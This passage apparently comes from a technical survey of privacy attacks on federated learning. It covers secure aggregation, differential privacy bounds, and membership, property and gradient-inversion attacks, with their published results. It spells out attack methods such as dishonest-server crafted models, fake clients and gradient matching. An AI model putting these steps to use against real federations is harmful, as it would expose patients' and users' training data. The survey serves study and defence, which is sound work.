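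Homomorphic encryption is the main alternative. It allows calculations on encrypted numbers, and decrypting the result gives the same answer as calculating with the originals. The clients encrypt their updates, the server adds them up without being able to read them, and whoever holds the key decrypts the total. If the clients keep the key, the server never sees even the sum, whereas masking reveals the sum to the server. But if all clients share one key, a single client that leaks it can expose everyone's updates.

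The drawback of computing on encrypted numbers is the time it takes. Bonawitz and colleagues rejected schemes based on the Paillier cryptosystem, which can add encrypted numbers, because they need a great deal of computation. Gilbert (2022), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, writes that deep learning on encrypted models or data is still difficult in large systems and on specialised hardware such as graphics processors. Encrypting only the sum takes much less computation than encrypting all of training, and the extra work is easier to manage for a few hospitals with their own servers than for thousands of phones.

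### An attack on masked models

Choi and colleagues also checked whether masking stops membership inference on individual clients. They divided photos from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten categories, among ten clients. Their attacker intercepted what a client sent and guessed whether given photos had been in that client's training data. The test used 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members, so about half the photos that a random guesser flagged would be members.

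When the clients trained on 5,000 photos between them, 70.4% of the photos that the attacker flagged in plain federated averaging were members. Masking lowered this to 49.8%. With 50,000 photos, the figure was 60.6% without masking and 49.1% with it, so even without masking the attack was weaker when each client had more data.

Choi and colleagues' result confirms that masked models look random to someone who intercepts them. It provides little evidence about a curious server, because they treated the server as trusted and never gave their attacker the sum. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) states that secure aggregation hides the messages but doesn't by itself limit what the released result reveals.

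### What the sum still reveals

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, measured this leak as the mutual information between the sum and one client's update. For one round in which each client sends a single gradient, they proved an upper limit of the form

I ≤ C · d* / ((N − 1) · B) + (d* / 2) · log(N / (N − 1))

Here N is the number of clients, B is the number of records in each client's batch, and C is a constant that depends on the distribution of the gradients. d* is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary (the rank of their covariance matrix). It can be much smaller than the number of parameters, so a larger model does not necessarily leak more.

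For large N, both terms shrink roughly as 1/N, so with ten times as many clients the leak is about a tenth as large. Larger batches also reduce the leak, while each further round adds to the total. In experiments with a CIFAR-10 image classifier, the estimated leak fell below 5% of the information in a client's batch once 20 clients took part.

Even 5% of a batch of photos is a lot of information when membership of one photo is a single bit. With 100 clients and d* = 1,000, the formula's second term alone comes to about 7 bits. The proof doesn't rule out a leak of that size, though an attacker may not be able to extract that much. Mutual information is also an average, and as Carlini and colleagues argued about attack scores, an average can hide the few people who are badly exposed. The proof also assumes that all clients draw their records from the same distribution, which is seldom true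 of phones or hospitals.

Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, looked at the worst case instead. They object that the limit by Elkordy and colleagues contains terms nobody can compute. In their test, the server knows that a client submitted one of two updates, x or x′, and has to decide which from the sum alone.

From the server's point of view, the other clients' updates act as noise. When there are many of them, their sum follows a bell curve, by the central limit theorem, and the server can estimate its shape by simulating clients on similar data. How easily it can tell x from x′ then depends on

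Δ = √((x − x′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x′))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. Δ is the distance between the candidates, measured in units of the noise that hides them. If Δ = 1, a server that sets its threshold to balance both kinds of error is wrong 31% of the time. If Δ = 5, it is wrong 0.6% of the time.

Ngo and colleagues trained very small networks with 100 clients, of whom 60, 70 or 90 took part in a round. For a 210-parameter network trained on census records, the attack's two error rates could be as low as 0.5% at the same time. They were lower still for a 7,850-parameter network trained on handwritten digits. Increasing participation from 60 to 90 clients barely improved privacy. These results are from the first round of training, when the server has the least information.

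The reason is that a long update gives the server many places to look. For updates of limited size, Ngo and colleagues show that the most distinguishable pair has

Δ ≥ 2√(d / n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of other clients. To get Δ down to 1, a round needs at least four times as many clients as the model has parameters, so a model with a million parameters would need four million clients. Splitting the model into smaller pieces and summing each separately doesn't help, because the leaks from the pieces add up.

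A training round on phones usually has 50 to 5,000 clients, and Ma and colleagues consider models of 1,000 to 500,000 parameters typical. For these sizes, the lower limit on Δ ranges from about 0.9 to 200. An image model trained by ten hospitals falls well within the unsafe range.

The paper's title slightly overstates what the test shows, though. The test involves deciding between two complete updates, which is different from deciding whether a client holds a particular record. Ngo and colleagues searched up to 5,000 simulated updates for the two that were easiest to tell apart. Updates computed with and without one record will usually be much closer together. Their test refutes the claim that summing gives every client a strong guarantee, but it doesn't measure how often a typical record would be found.

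In both analyses, leakage depends on the ratio of dimensions to clients. The analyses differ in which dimensions count and in whether the leakage is average or worst-case. The worst case seems the right one for a privacy guarantee, so a guarantee requires noise in addition to the masks.

### Sums from many rounds

The server receives a new sum in each round, usually from a different selection of clients. Suppose A and B take part in the first round, B and C in the second, and A and C in the third, and their updates are 5, 2 and 4 in every round. The server receives 7, then 6, then 9. Adding the first and third sums and subtracting the second gives 7 + 9 − 6 = 10, which is twice A's update.

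Real updates change from round to round, so the equations hold only approximately and the server needs many more of them. In 2021 Maximilian Lam and colleagues used linear regression to recover each client's average update from these equations. The method needs updates that vary little, and it has to estimate every model parameter for every client.

*Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023) describes a simpler attack for a server that wants to learn only one property of each client, such as whether it trained on a given record. In each round, the server uses its own data to train a linear detector for that property. The detector multiplies each entry of an update by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its score for a sum of updates equals the sum of its scores for the separate updates. The server can therefore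 score the total and, because it chose which clients took part in each round, solve for a few numbers per client instead of millions.

These estimates are slightly biased but vary much less, and Kerkouche and colleagues report that they allow more accurate membership inference than fully recovered updates do. The attack does not alter training, so no client can detect it. The same method can also identify clients that sabotage the model, for instance by gradient ascent, even though masking hides their individual updates.

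A client's exposure depends on how often it takes part. A phone that joins once appears in a single equation, which isn't enough to separate its update from the others. Hospitals that all join every round are also safe from this attack, because the server only sees the total for the whole group. When the group changes, however, the server can compare totals. If C misses one round late in training, when updates are fairly stable, the total drops from 11 to 7, and the difference, 4, is C's update. The clients most at risk are therefore those that join often but not always, such as a few hundred regional clinics from which the server picks some each round.

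### Different models for different clients

An honest-but-curious server has to wait for such differences to appear, but a dishonest server can isolate one client in a single round, whatever the group size.

*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* describes an attack that exploits the server's control over the model from which each client starts training. The server sends the real model to its target, C, and sends A and B a version altered so that training on it produces no change, whatever data they hold. Their updates are both 0 and C's is 4, so the sum that the server legitimately receives, 4, is C's update. The masks work as they should, and a perfect protocol would fail in the same way, because proofs of secure aggregation take the clients' inputs as given, and in federated learning the server can influence them.

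A and B could notice, because an all-zero update is very unusual. If their software then refused to take part, the server would have too few clients to remove the masks. C can't notice anything, since its model is genuine.

A subtler version is hard to spot because it affects only two parameters, and a partly trained network has many zero gradients anyway. The server alters the other clients' models so that these parameters always have zero gradients, and alters the target's model so that they have nonzero gradients only if a chosen record is in the batch. In tests with an image classifier, this revealed whether the record was there with about 99% accuracy for batches of up to 128 images.

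Kerkouche and colleagues still consider passive attacks the more practical threat, partly because cryptographic checks can stop a dishonest server.

### Masks tied to the model, and what they leave open

In one such check, clients compare the models they received by exchanging signed copies or hashes (short fingerprints) of them. But on phones all messages pass through the server, and the comparison can add a round of communication, during which more phones drop out.

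*Eluding Secure Aggregation* also proposes a change that needs no extra messages. Each client in a pair computes its mask from their shared secret and the model it received, or a hash of that model. The two masks cancel if both clients received the same model; otherwise they are unrelated and don't cancel.

In the example, suppose A and B receive the altered model and C the real one. A and B still agree on 7. A adds −3 for its mask with C, but C, computing from a different model, gets −8 and subtracts that. B adds 6, where C gets 1. The clients send:

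- A: 0 + 7 − 3 = 4
- B: 0 − 7 + 6 = −1
- C: 4 + 8 − 1 = 11

The total of 14 is C's update of 4 plus a remainder of 10 from the masks. The server can't subtract the remainder without knowing the masks, so if it sends clients different models, it gets a sum it can't use.

The defence does nothing against a server that sends the same crafted model to everyone, because all the masks cancel and the server gets the sum of the updates, which the model was designed to make revealing. The server could use this sum to check whether anyone in the group holds a chosen record, although it wouldn't learn whose record it was, and some crafted models let it recover the training images themselves. The defence also doesn't suit asynchronous training, in which clients normally start from different versions of the model. *Eluding Secure Aggregation* leaves that problem open.

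Secure aggregation also fails if the other clients are fake. Gilbert describes how a server can create as many fake clients as it likes and put them in a round with one real client. The fake clients hold the same model as the target, so the masks cancel, and the server knows their updates because it made them up. If A and B are fake, the server subtracts 5 and 2 from 11 and gets C's update, 4.

The usual way to stop the server from placing itself between clients while they exchange keys is a public-key infrastructure, a trusted body that vouches for each client's key. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that the server could carry out this attack without one. They accepted the risk because phones had no other way to authenticate each other, and because outsiders could audit the small piece of code involved. Gilbert objects that such a body can be bribed, hacked or impersonated, and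 that a verified key identifies the recipient of a message but doesn't show that the recipient is honest. He proposes that each client add noise to its model, in an amount that grows with the number of clients, so that averaging removes most of the noise's effect.

Gilbert's objection seems hard to answer for phones, because a user cannot know whether the other 999 participants are people. It matters much less for hospitals, because ten of them can exchange keys directly and each can know that the other nine exist. In a group that small, however, the sum itself gives each hospital's update little protection.

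## 2018 to 2025: differential privacy and its cost

Under secure aggregation, only the other clients' updates hide a client's contribution to the sum, and Ngo and colleagues found that they hide it poorly when a model has many parameters. Deliberately added random noise hides it better, because the designers know the noise's distribution and can prove how much it hides. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is the standard way to state and prove such guarantees.

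### The definition

Take a training algorithm A that involves some randomness, and two data sets, S and S′, that differ in a single record. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set R of possible outputs,

Pr[A(S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ R] + δ

The output is whatever the attacker sees, such as one client's update or the whole series of global models. R can be any event, such as "the model's loss on this scan is below 0.1". If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, including a person's record in the data can make an event at most about 11% more likely, because e^0.1 is about 1.11. The maximum factor is 2.7 at ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. Many papers call ε the privacy budget.

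The other number, δ, allows for rare failures. A program that published all its data with probability δ and otherwise published nothing would satisfy the definition, so people usually set δ to less than one divided by the number of records.

The guarantee still holds after any later processing, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. However, the ε values add up over rounds, so an algorithm with ε = 0.1 in each of 100 rounds has a total ε of at most 10. In 2016, Martín Abadi and colleagues at Google published the moments accountant, which can be used to prove a lower total for the same noise.

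### Clipping and noise

Noise can hide a client's influence on the model only if that influence is limited, so the client first shortens any update longer than a limit C, called the clipping bound. For example, an update that changes two parameters by 3 and 4 has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. If C is 1, the client divides the update by 5 and gets 0.6 and 0.8. Updates shorter than C stay as they are. The client or the server then adds random noise to every parameter, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation sC, where s is the noise multiplier. A larger s gives a smaller ε.

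To hide single records, a client clips while it trains. For each batch, it computes a separate gradient for every record, shortens those longer than C, sums them, adds noise, divides by the batch size and takes a step. Abadi and colleagues called this DP-SGD. To hide a client's whole contribution, the client trains normally and clips the finished update. Robin Geyer and colleagues proposed this for federated learning in 2017, and McMahan and colleagues used it to train language models in a 2018 paper.

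### What is hidden, and who adds the noise

A value of ε is hard to interpret without knowing what the guarantee covers, which may be one record, one client's entire data set, or one person with records at several clients. The choice matters most for hospitals, because hiding one scan does little for a patient who had twelve, and hiding the whole hospital's data protects far more than any patient needs.

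A trusted server can add the noise after averaging, or each client can add enough to hide its own update. The clients can also add small shares that together are enough, while secure aggregation hides the individual updates.

Papers often merge the two questions under the label "local differential privacy", and the same ε gives a different guarantee in each of the following three. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) uses the label for clients training with DP-SGD, which hides records. *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suri, Kanani and colleagues, 2022) includes a version in which the client hides its whole data set. *Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2023) uses the label for noise that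 clients add to each record before they train.

### Why hiding the client model costs most

Suppose n clients each clip their update to length at most C. Adding or removing one client then changes the sum of the updates by at most C, so the server can hide whether any one client took part by adding noise of standard deviation sC to the sum. Dividing by n leaves noise of standard deviation sC/n on the mean.

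If each of n clients adds its own noise with standard deviation sC, the noise terms partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of sC√n and their mean has one of sC/√n. This is √n times as much noise as when the server adds it once, which means 10 times as much for 100 clients and 100 times as much for 10,000.

| Who adds the noise | Noise on the mean | Who can still read a client's clean update |
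|---|---|---|
| The server, once | sC/n | The server |
| Each client, enough to hide itself | sC/√n | Nobody |
| All clients jointly, under secure aggregation | sC/n | Nobody, as long as the masks work and most clients are honest |

More parameters make this worse. A clipped update has length C however many parameters it changes, but the noise is added to every parameter, so its total length is about sC√d for a model with d parameters. With a million parameters and s = 1, a client that hides itself sends noise about 1,000 times as long as its update. The server must average over many clients to recover a usable signal. For this million-parameter model, the next table gives the length of the noise on the mean update divided by the greatest possible length of that update.

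| Clients in the round | Server or joint noise | Each client's own noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 |

Training can still work at ratios above 1, because the noise points in a new random direction each round while useful updates tend to point in similar directions. But it then needs more rounds, and each round adds to ε. A round would need a million clients, one per parameter, for the last column to fall to 1. This is close to what Ngo and colleagues found when they studied how many other clients' updates would hide one update without added noise.

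Naseri and colleagues ran a similar experiment on handwritten characters at ε = 3, with 2,400 clients, 1% of them taking part in each round. When the server added noise to hide whole clients, the model's accuracy fell from 90% to 78%. When the clients added noise to hide only single records, it fell from 92% to 62%. Hiding single records is the weaker guarantee, but it reduced accuracy more because the clients added the noise.

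Noise added by the server does not hide a client from the server itself, which receives the clean updates. Clients must trust it to clip them and add noise as agreed. Naseri and colleagues argue that this requires much less trust than handing over the data, but the attacks on single updates by Melis and colleagues and by Nasr and colleagues make the difference look smaller.

In theory, joint noise seems the best compromise. Each client adds noise of only sC/√n, a hundredth of the full amount when there are 10,000 clients. The masks hide the individual updates, which so little noise would barely protect, and the sum carries the full sC. Joint noise also weakens the attack in which a server sends altered models so that every client except the target returns zeros. The other clients still add their shares of noise, so the target's update reaches the server with the full amount.

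The weakness of this approach is that each client depends on noise added by the others. Colluding clients can tell the server what noise they added, and if half of all clients do so, the remaining noise falls to 71% of what the guarantee requires. When clients drop out, their noise is missing unless the others add extra. If 999 of 1,000 clients are Gilbert's fakes, the real one is protected only by its own share, about 3% of the required noise. A client that adds the full amount itself doesn't have this problem.

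### How far the guarantee limits membership inference

An attack's membership advantage is its true-positive rate (TPR) minus its false-positive rate (FPR). Guessing gives 0 and a perfect attack gives 1. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, proved that for any attack on an (ε, δ)-differentially private training algorithm,

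advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

The proof applies the definition to each of the attack's two possible outputs. The output "member" gives TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and the output "non-member" gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ. Adding the two inequalities and solving for TPR − FPR gives the limit.

Earlier limits were looser. Samuel Yeom and colleagues' limit, e^ε − 1, exceeds 1 when ε is above about 0.69, and so has no effect beyond that point. Úlfar Erlingsson and colleagues' limit allows an advantage of 0.63 at ε = 1, compared with 0.46 under the newer one.

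An average can hide the people an attacker is most certain about, so a limit at a fixed false-positive rate is also useful. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) derives one. An attack that wrongly labels a share α of non-members as members can find at most a share of the members equal to the smaller of e^ε · α + δ and 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − α). The table gives both limits for δ = 0.00001. The accuracy column assumes equal numbers of members and non-members.

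| ε | Greatest advantage | Greatest accuracy | Most members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 88% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 98% | 5.5% |
| 8 | over 0.99 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 4, the limit on an attacker's average success is nearly useless, but the guarantee still prevents an attacker who wrongly labels almost no non-members as members from identifying more than about one member in 18. At ε = 8, the guarantee rules out practically nothing by either measure.

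Neither limit restricts the share of accusations that are correct. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) shows that when δ is above zero, this share has no general limit unless the attack makes accusations reasonably often. For example, a program might publish all its data with probability δ. An attacker who accuses people only when that happens is always right, but almost never accuses anyone.

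The proof covers an attacker who knows every training record but one and has only two candidates for the last, so it also covers all weaker attackers. But it assumes that the training records are independent draws from the same source as the non-members. Humphries and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails, using six real data sets and standard attacks that had no information about how the records were related. When a clustering algorithm split the data into similar members and similar non-members, the attacks could identify members perfectly, even after differentially private training. The attacks also did better when all the members came from one health region or hospital and the non-members came from others.

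This happens because the definition limits the effect of one record, while many similar records can shape the model together. For k related records the limit on their joint effect is kε, so ten related records at ε = 0.1 get only the protection of ε = 1. Humphries and colleagues stress that this is not a flaw in differential privacy. An attacker who learns that a model was trained on patients from one town, and that someone comes from that town, could infer that this person's record was probably used, even if it had been left out. In that sense the patient lost nothing by taking part, but the attacker still knows more than before.

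Clients in a federation are like this by default, since a hospital's patients mostly come from its own area. A record-level guarantee therefore probably does little to stop an attacker from learning which hospital a patient attended.

### Four clients, with and without noise

Naseri and colleagues reran the membership attacks of Nasr and colleagues with the same four-client set-up. They first looked for an ε at which the model still worked acceptably, then attacked that model. Either the clients used differential privacy to protect individual records, at ε = 8.6, or a trusted server used it to protect whole clients, at ε = 5.8. In the table, "active" means that either a participant used gradient ascent or the server used it on an isolated client. Random guessing scores 50%.

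| Data set and noise | Model accuracy | Server, passive | Server, active | Participant, passive | Participant, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, none | 82% | 84% | 91% | 73% | 75% |
| CIFAR100, by clients | 68% | 58% | 53% | 52% | 55% |
| CIFAR100, by server | 69% | – | – | 58% | 52% |
| Purchase100, none | 84% | 71% | 82% | 65% | 68% |
| Purchase100, by clients | 65% | 51% | 62% | 58% | 54% |
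| Purchase100, by server | 70% | – | – | 53% | 55% |
| Texas100, none | 56% | 65% | 71% | 62% | 66% |
| Texas100, by clients | 48% | 55% | 59% | 56% | 58% |
| Texas100, by server | 45% | – | – | 54% | 52% |

Both kinds of noise brought most attacks close to random guessing. The cells for the server are blank where it added the noise itself, because Naseri and colleagues assumed it was trustworthy. With client noise on CIFAR100, the active attack did worse than the passive one even though the active attacker is stronger, so differences of a few points here are probably due to chance.

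The paper describes the loss of accuracy, between 8 and 19 percentage points, as tolerable. On CIFAR100, the share of wrong answers rose from 18% to about 32%. A hospital would probably not accept a loss of this size in a diagnostic model.

Clipping alone had almost no effect. With a clipping bound of 15 and no noise, a passive participant's attack accuracy on CIFAR100 fell from 73% to 72%. Adding a little noise (standard deviation 0.006) reduced it to 70%. Some papers call this combination "weak differential privacy", although the noise is too small to give a meaningful ε, especially as privacy loss accumulates over the rounds.

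The guarantee cannot explain the good results with stronger noise. At ε = 8.6 it would allow an attack to be right 99.98% of the time, but the best attack was right 62% of the time. Part of this gap is expected because the guarantee covers the worst case. The noise also makes it harder for a model to fit individual records, which is what these attacks detect. But the attacks were designed for updates without noise and did not correct for it, so a better-adapted attack might close some of the gap.

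### Traits survive the noise

Naseri and colleagues also repeated the property inference attack of Melis and colleagues. The clients trained a model over 300 rounds to tell men from women in face photos, and one client, the attacker, tried to infer race from the updates. Only the attacker and the target had photos with the trait. Melis and colleagues had not got training with client-level noise to converge, but Naseri and colleagues did so by accepting a larger ε.

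| Clients | Attack AUC, no noise | Client noise, ε = 10.7 | Server noise, ε = 8.1 | Model accuracy, no noise | Client noise, ε = 10.7 | Server noise, ε = 8.1 | Server noise, ε = 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 90% | 83% | 85% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 89% | 81% | 83% | 57% |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 87% | 78% | 79% | 53% |
| 30 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 81% | 68% | 73% | 51% |

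The noise hardly changed the attack. Adding clients did weaken it, but only because the attacker was a participant and not the server.

Noise added by the clients failed, as Melis and colleagues had predicted, because it hides only single records. Noise added by the server hides a client's whole contribution and should work in principle, but at ε = 8.1 the guarantee is very weak, as the membership limits show. At ε = 4.7 the model's accuracy on a two-class task was only 51% to 59%, so it was of little use. Naseri and colleagues found no setting that gave both a useful model and protection. They expect better results with thousands of clients, but note that medical federations are often small.

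### The price of hiding a whole client

Naseri and colleagues changed both what was protected and who added the noise in their tests. Suri and colleagues changed only what was protected, holding ε at 4 and letting the clients add the noise. They used handwritten digits and letters from 3,500 people. Half of the writers were in the training data, with about 140 images each, spread over 16 clients. The attacker had the final model's answers and other samples of a person's handwriting. To decide whether that person's writing was in the training data, it checked whether the model's loss on those samples was low.

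| What the noise hides | Model accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no noise) | 91.9% | 82% |
| One image | 85.1% | 73% |
| One person's images | 81.5% | 65% |
| A client's whole data set | 41.0% | 51% |

Hiding the client's whole data set made the attack no better than guessing, but the model lost more than half its accuracy, and Suri and colleagues call the result impractical. Hiding each person lowers accuracy by only a few points more than hiding each image and protects what patients probably care about, but it lets the server learn about the client as an institution, such as what kinds of patients it treats. The loss of accuracy is also larger at smaller ε. At ε = 0.5, model accuracy was 57.4% when the noise hid a person and 68.9% when it hid an image.

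Only 16 clients took part, and more would have helped because the clients added the noise themselves. The attacker was also weak because it saw the global model but not the clients' updates. The 51% is therefore weaker evidence of the protection than the 41% is of its downside.

### A dishonest server against noisy data

Clients can also add noise to their records before training, so that they compute even the gradient from noisy data. In experiments by Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, each client used a ready-made network, ResNet-18, to turn each photo into an embedding of 512 numbers. The client wrote these numbers as bits, flipped some at random and trained on the result. The flipping method, BitRand, is less likely to flip the bits that matter most for accuracy.

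The attacker was a dishonest server that tried to find out whether a client held a particular photo. It prepared a neuron meant to be active only for that photo, so that a nonzero gradient would show the photo was there, as in the two-parameter attack on secure aggregation. One layer of neurons can't single out a photo, because each neuron splits the space of possible inputs with a flat boundary, and any photo on its active side has neighbours there too. The server therefore used 1,000 neurons in one layer and a single neuron in the next. Because the client's flipping method added noise, the server ran the target photo through that method many times and trained the neuron to respond to all the noisy copies and to nothing else.

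Without noise the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time, in a single round. With it, success depended on ε:

- At ε of 9 or more, it was right about 99% of the time.
- From ε = 5 upwards, it was right at least 77% of the time on all three sets of photos, and the model's accuracy was still acceptable.
- At ε between 3 and 4, the lowest success rates were 67% on faces, 62% on CIFAR-10 and 58% on a ten-category part of ImageNet, a large photo collection.
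- At ε of 1 or 2, the noise severely damaged the model.

In the ImageNet test, at ε of 4 and below, the attack wrongly flagged more than half of the photos that the client didn't have. So the attack mostly stops working somewhere around ε = 3, but by then the model is already getting worse.

With another flipping method, OME, the attack was right about 90% of the time or more at every ε from 1 to 10, and the model's accuracy also hardly changed. A method that actually provided ε = 1 would limit the attack to 73% accuracy at most. As used there, OME evidently gave much less protection than its ε suggests.

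Adding noise to the gradients, as in DP-SGD, would make the same attacks harder, because the server could no longer check for an exact zero. Nguyen, Lai and colleagues reply that the server can repeat the attack over many rounds and average the noise away. Averaging 100 results reduces the noise tenfold. This doesn't break the privacy guarantee, since each result adds to the total ε, and a client that tracked the total could refuse to continue. But clients have little data from which to choose an ε, so they usually take both the ε and the noise method from the server, which lets a malicious server set the limits on its own attack.

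### When the attack must succeed

In *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained neuron with one the server can specify directly, and proved how often the attack succeeds.

Suppose a record is a single number and the target is 5. Two neurons compute max(x − 5, 0) and max(5 − x, 0), which add up to the distance between x and 5. A third computes max(0.5 − distance, 0), so it is active only within 0.5 of the target. Its gradient is nonzero if the client holds a 5 and zero if the client holds only a 3 and a 7. The method works the same way for real embeddings, but needs a pair of neurons for each number in the embedding.

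Noise causes two kinds of error. It can turn the 5 into a 6, so that the server misses it, or turn a 7 into a 5, which is a false alarm. Let P be the probability that noise moves a record out of its own neighbourhood, n the number of records in the batch, and m the number of values that a noisy record can take. Then

advantage ≥ 1 − P · (n + m − 1) / (m − 1)

When m is very large, this is about 1 − P. The attack can therefore fail only if the noise often makes one record look like another, and a model trained on such records has the same difficulty telling them apart.

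For the simplest noise method, randomised response, the client reports the true value with probability e^ε / (e^ε + m − 1) and otherwise picks a different one at random. The formula becomes

advantage ≥ (e^ε − n) / (e^ε + m − 1)

With 64 records and 100 possible values, the server is guaranteed to be right at least 97% of the time at ε = 8 and at least 84% of the time at ε = 6. At ε = 4 the theorem gives no guarantee, because e⁴ is about 55, less than the number of records. The attack may still work there.

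The attack's success rate came close to 100% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as ε approached 6. Keeping it under 80% on CIFAR-10 with BitRand reduced the model's accuracy by at least 20%.

Another version targets vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention layers to compare them. The server sets one part of an attention layer, called a head, to ignore the target patch and leaves another head unchanged. If the patch is present, the two heads' outputs differ, and the difference shows up in the gradient. The attack's success rate neared 100% at ε = 3, a setting at which the model had already lost much of its accuracy. A guarantee of ε = 3 for a whole image would cap success at 95%. But the clients added noise to each of the 49 patches separately, so the stated ε seems to cover a single patch, and the total for the image could be as high as 147.

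The attacks are weaker on text. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues tested them on four language models, including BERT and GPT-1, with three noise methods. At ε = 2 the attacks were right between 50% and 63% of the time, so this much noise nearly stops them. At ε = 6 the version with the distance neurons was right at least 97% of the time against randomised response, but only 69% to 88% against the other two methods. The paper does not report how well the language models worked with the noise added, so it is unclear whether ε = 2 would be usable for text.

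## 2019 to 2025: rebuilding training images from an update

Membership and source inference both start from a record the attacker already has, whereas reconstruction produces a copy of the client's training data from the update alone. Researchers agree that this can work, because in the simplest case it takes a single division. They disagree about how often it would work against a real federation, where clients train modern networks on many images for many steps.

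### The layer that gives its input away

In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a number called the bias and passes the sum on. With two inputs,

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The client works out how the loss L changes with each parameter. By the chain rule, ∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂z, and ∂L/∂wⱼ = ∂L/∂z · xⱼ. The weight gradient is therefore the bias gradient times the input:

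∂L/∂wⱼ = ∂L/∂b · xⱼ

The client sends both gradients, so dividing one by the other returns the input.

Suppose a record consists of the values 0.2 and 0.7, and the bias gradient is 0.5. The weight gradients are then 0.10 and 0.35. The server recovers the record by computing 0.10 / 0.5 = 0.2 and 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7. It doesn't need the label or any knowledge of the later layers. If the client takes one step of size 0.1 and sends its parameter changes instead, the server receives −0.010, −0.035 and −0.050, and the ratios are the same. The division fails only if the bias gradient is zero.

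If the batch contains a second record, the division gives a blend of the two. If the second record is (0.6, 0.1) and has a bias gradient of 0.3, its weight gradients are 0.18 and 0.03. The server sees only the totals, 0.28 and 0.38 for the weights and 0.8 for the bias, and dividing the weight totals by the bias total gives (0.35, 0.475).

Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass a sum on only if it is positive and otherwise have a gradient of zero. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that if only one image in a batch activates a neuron, an attacker can rebuild that image exactly from the update, however large the batch is.

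Image classifiers usually begin with convolutional layers, so dividing the gradients of a later fully connected layer returns the features that reached it, not the pixels. Some attacks work backwards from there, layer by layer. According to *SoK*, a 2025 study of gradient leakage by Jiacheng Du, Jiahui Hu and colleagues, these succeed only on shallow, fully connected networks or single images. (SoK stands for "systematisation of knowledge", and the review of data minimisation with the same short title is a different work.)

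### Matching gradients

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, found a method that doesn't depend on any particular layer. The attacker knows the model and the client's gradient, g, and proceeds as follows:

1. Fill a dummy image with random noise and give it a random label.
2. Compute the gradient that the model would produce on this dummy.
3. Measure its distance from the client's gradient.
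4. Change the dummy's pixels and label slightly so that the distance shrinks, and return to step 2.

In symbols, the attacker looks for the image x and label y that minimise

‖∇L(x, y) − g‖²

The attack reverses training by holding the parameters fixed and adjusting the data. Zhu and colleagues recovered images pixel by pixel and texts word by word. But Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) reported in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that the method worked only on simple networks and batches of up to eight small photos. The method also often failed to settle on an answer or found the wrong label.

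*iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that an attacker can work out the label directly from the gradients instead of searching for it. In an ordinary classifier, the gradient at each output is the model's probability for that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. If the model gives a photo of a cat 0.3 for "cat", 0.6 for "dog" and 0.1 for "ship", the three gradients are −0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, and the only negative one is for the correct label. Labels can themselves be sensitive, for instance when they record what someone bought.

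The attack became a serious threat to larger networks with Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*. They compared only the directions of the two gradients, not their lengths, because a trained network fits its data well and its gradients are short. They also penalised images in which neighbouring pixels differ a lot, as they do in noise. The attacker then minimises

1 − ⟨∇L(x, y), g⟩ / (‖∇L(x, y)‖ · ‖g‖) + λ · TV(x)

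The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. TV, the total variation, is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the weight given to smoothness. Geiping and colleagues recovered recognisable high-resolution images from trained networks and concluded that averaging over several images or steps does not protect users. Huang and colleagues reported that the attack works on batches of up to 100 small photos, or on a single large one.

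### Why batches and local steps get in the way

Each image the client adds to a batch adds unknowns, while the number of gradient entries stays the same. A colour photo of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. ResNet20, a small image classifier, has about 270,000 parameters, so a batch of 88 such photos has more unknowns than the gradient has entries. Du and colleagues prove that different batches can then produce the same gradient, so a batch that matches the gradient perfectly may still not be the client's. They expect attacks to fail at much smaller batch sizes, because many gradient entries are zero and the attacker's computing power is limited.

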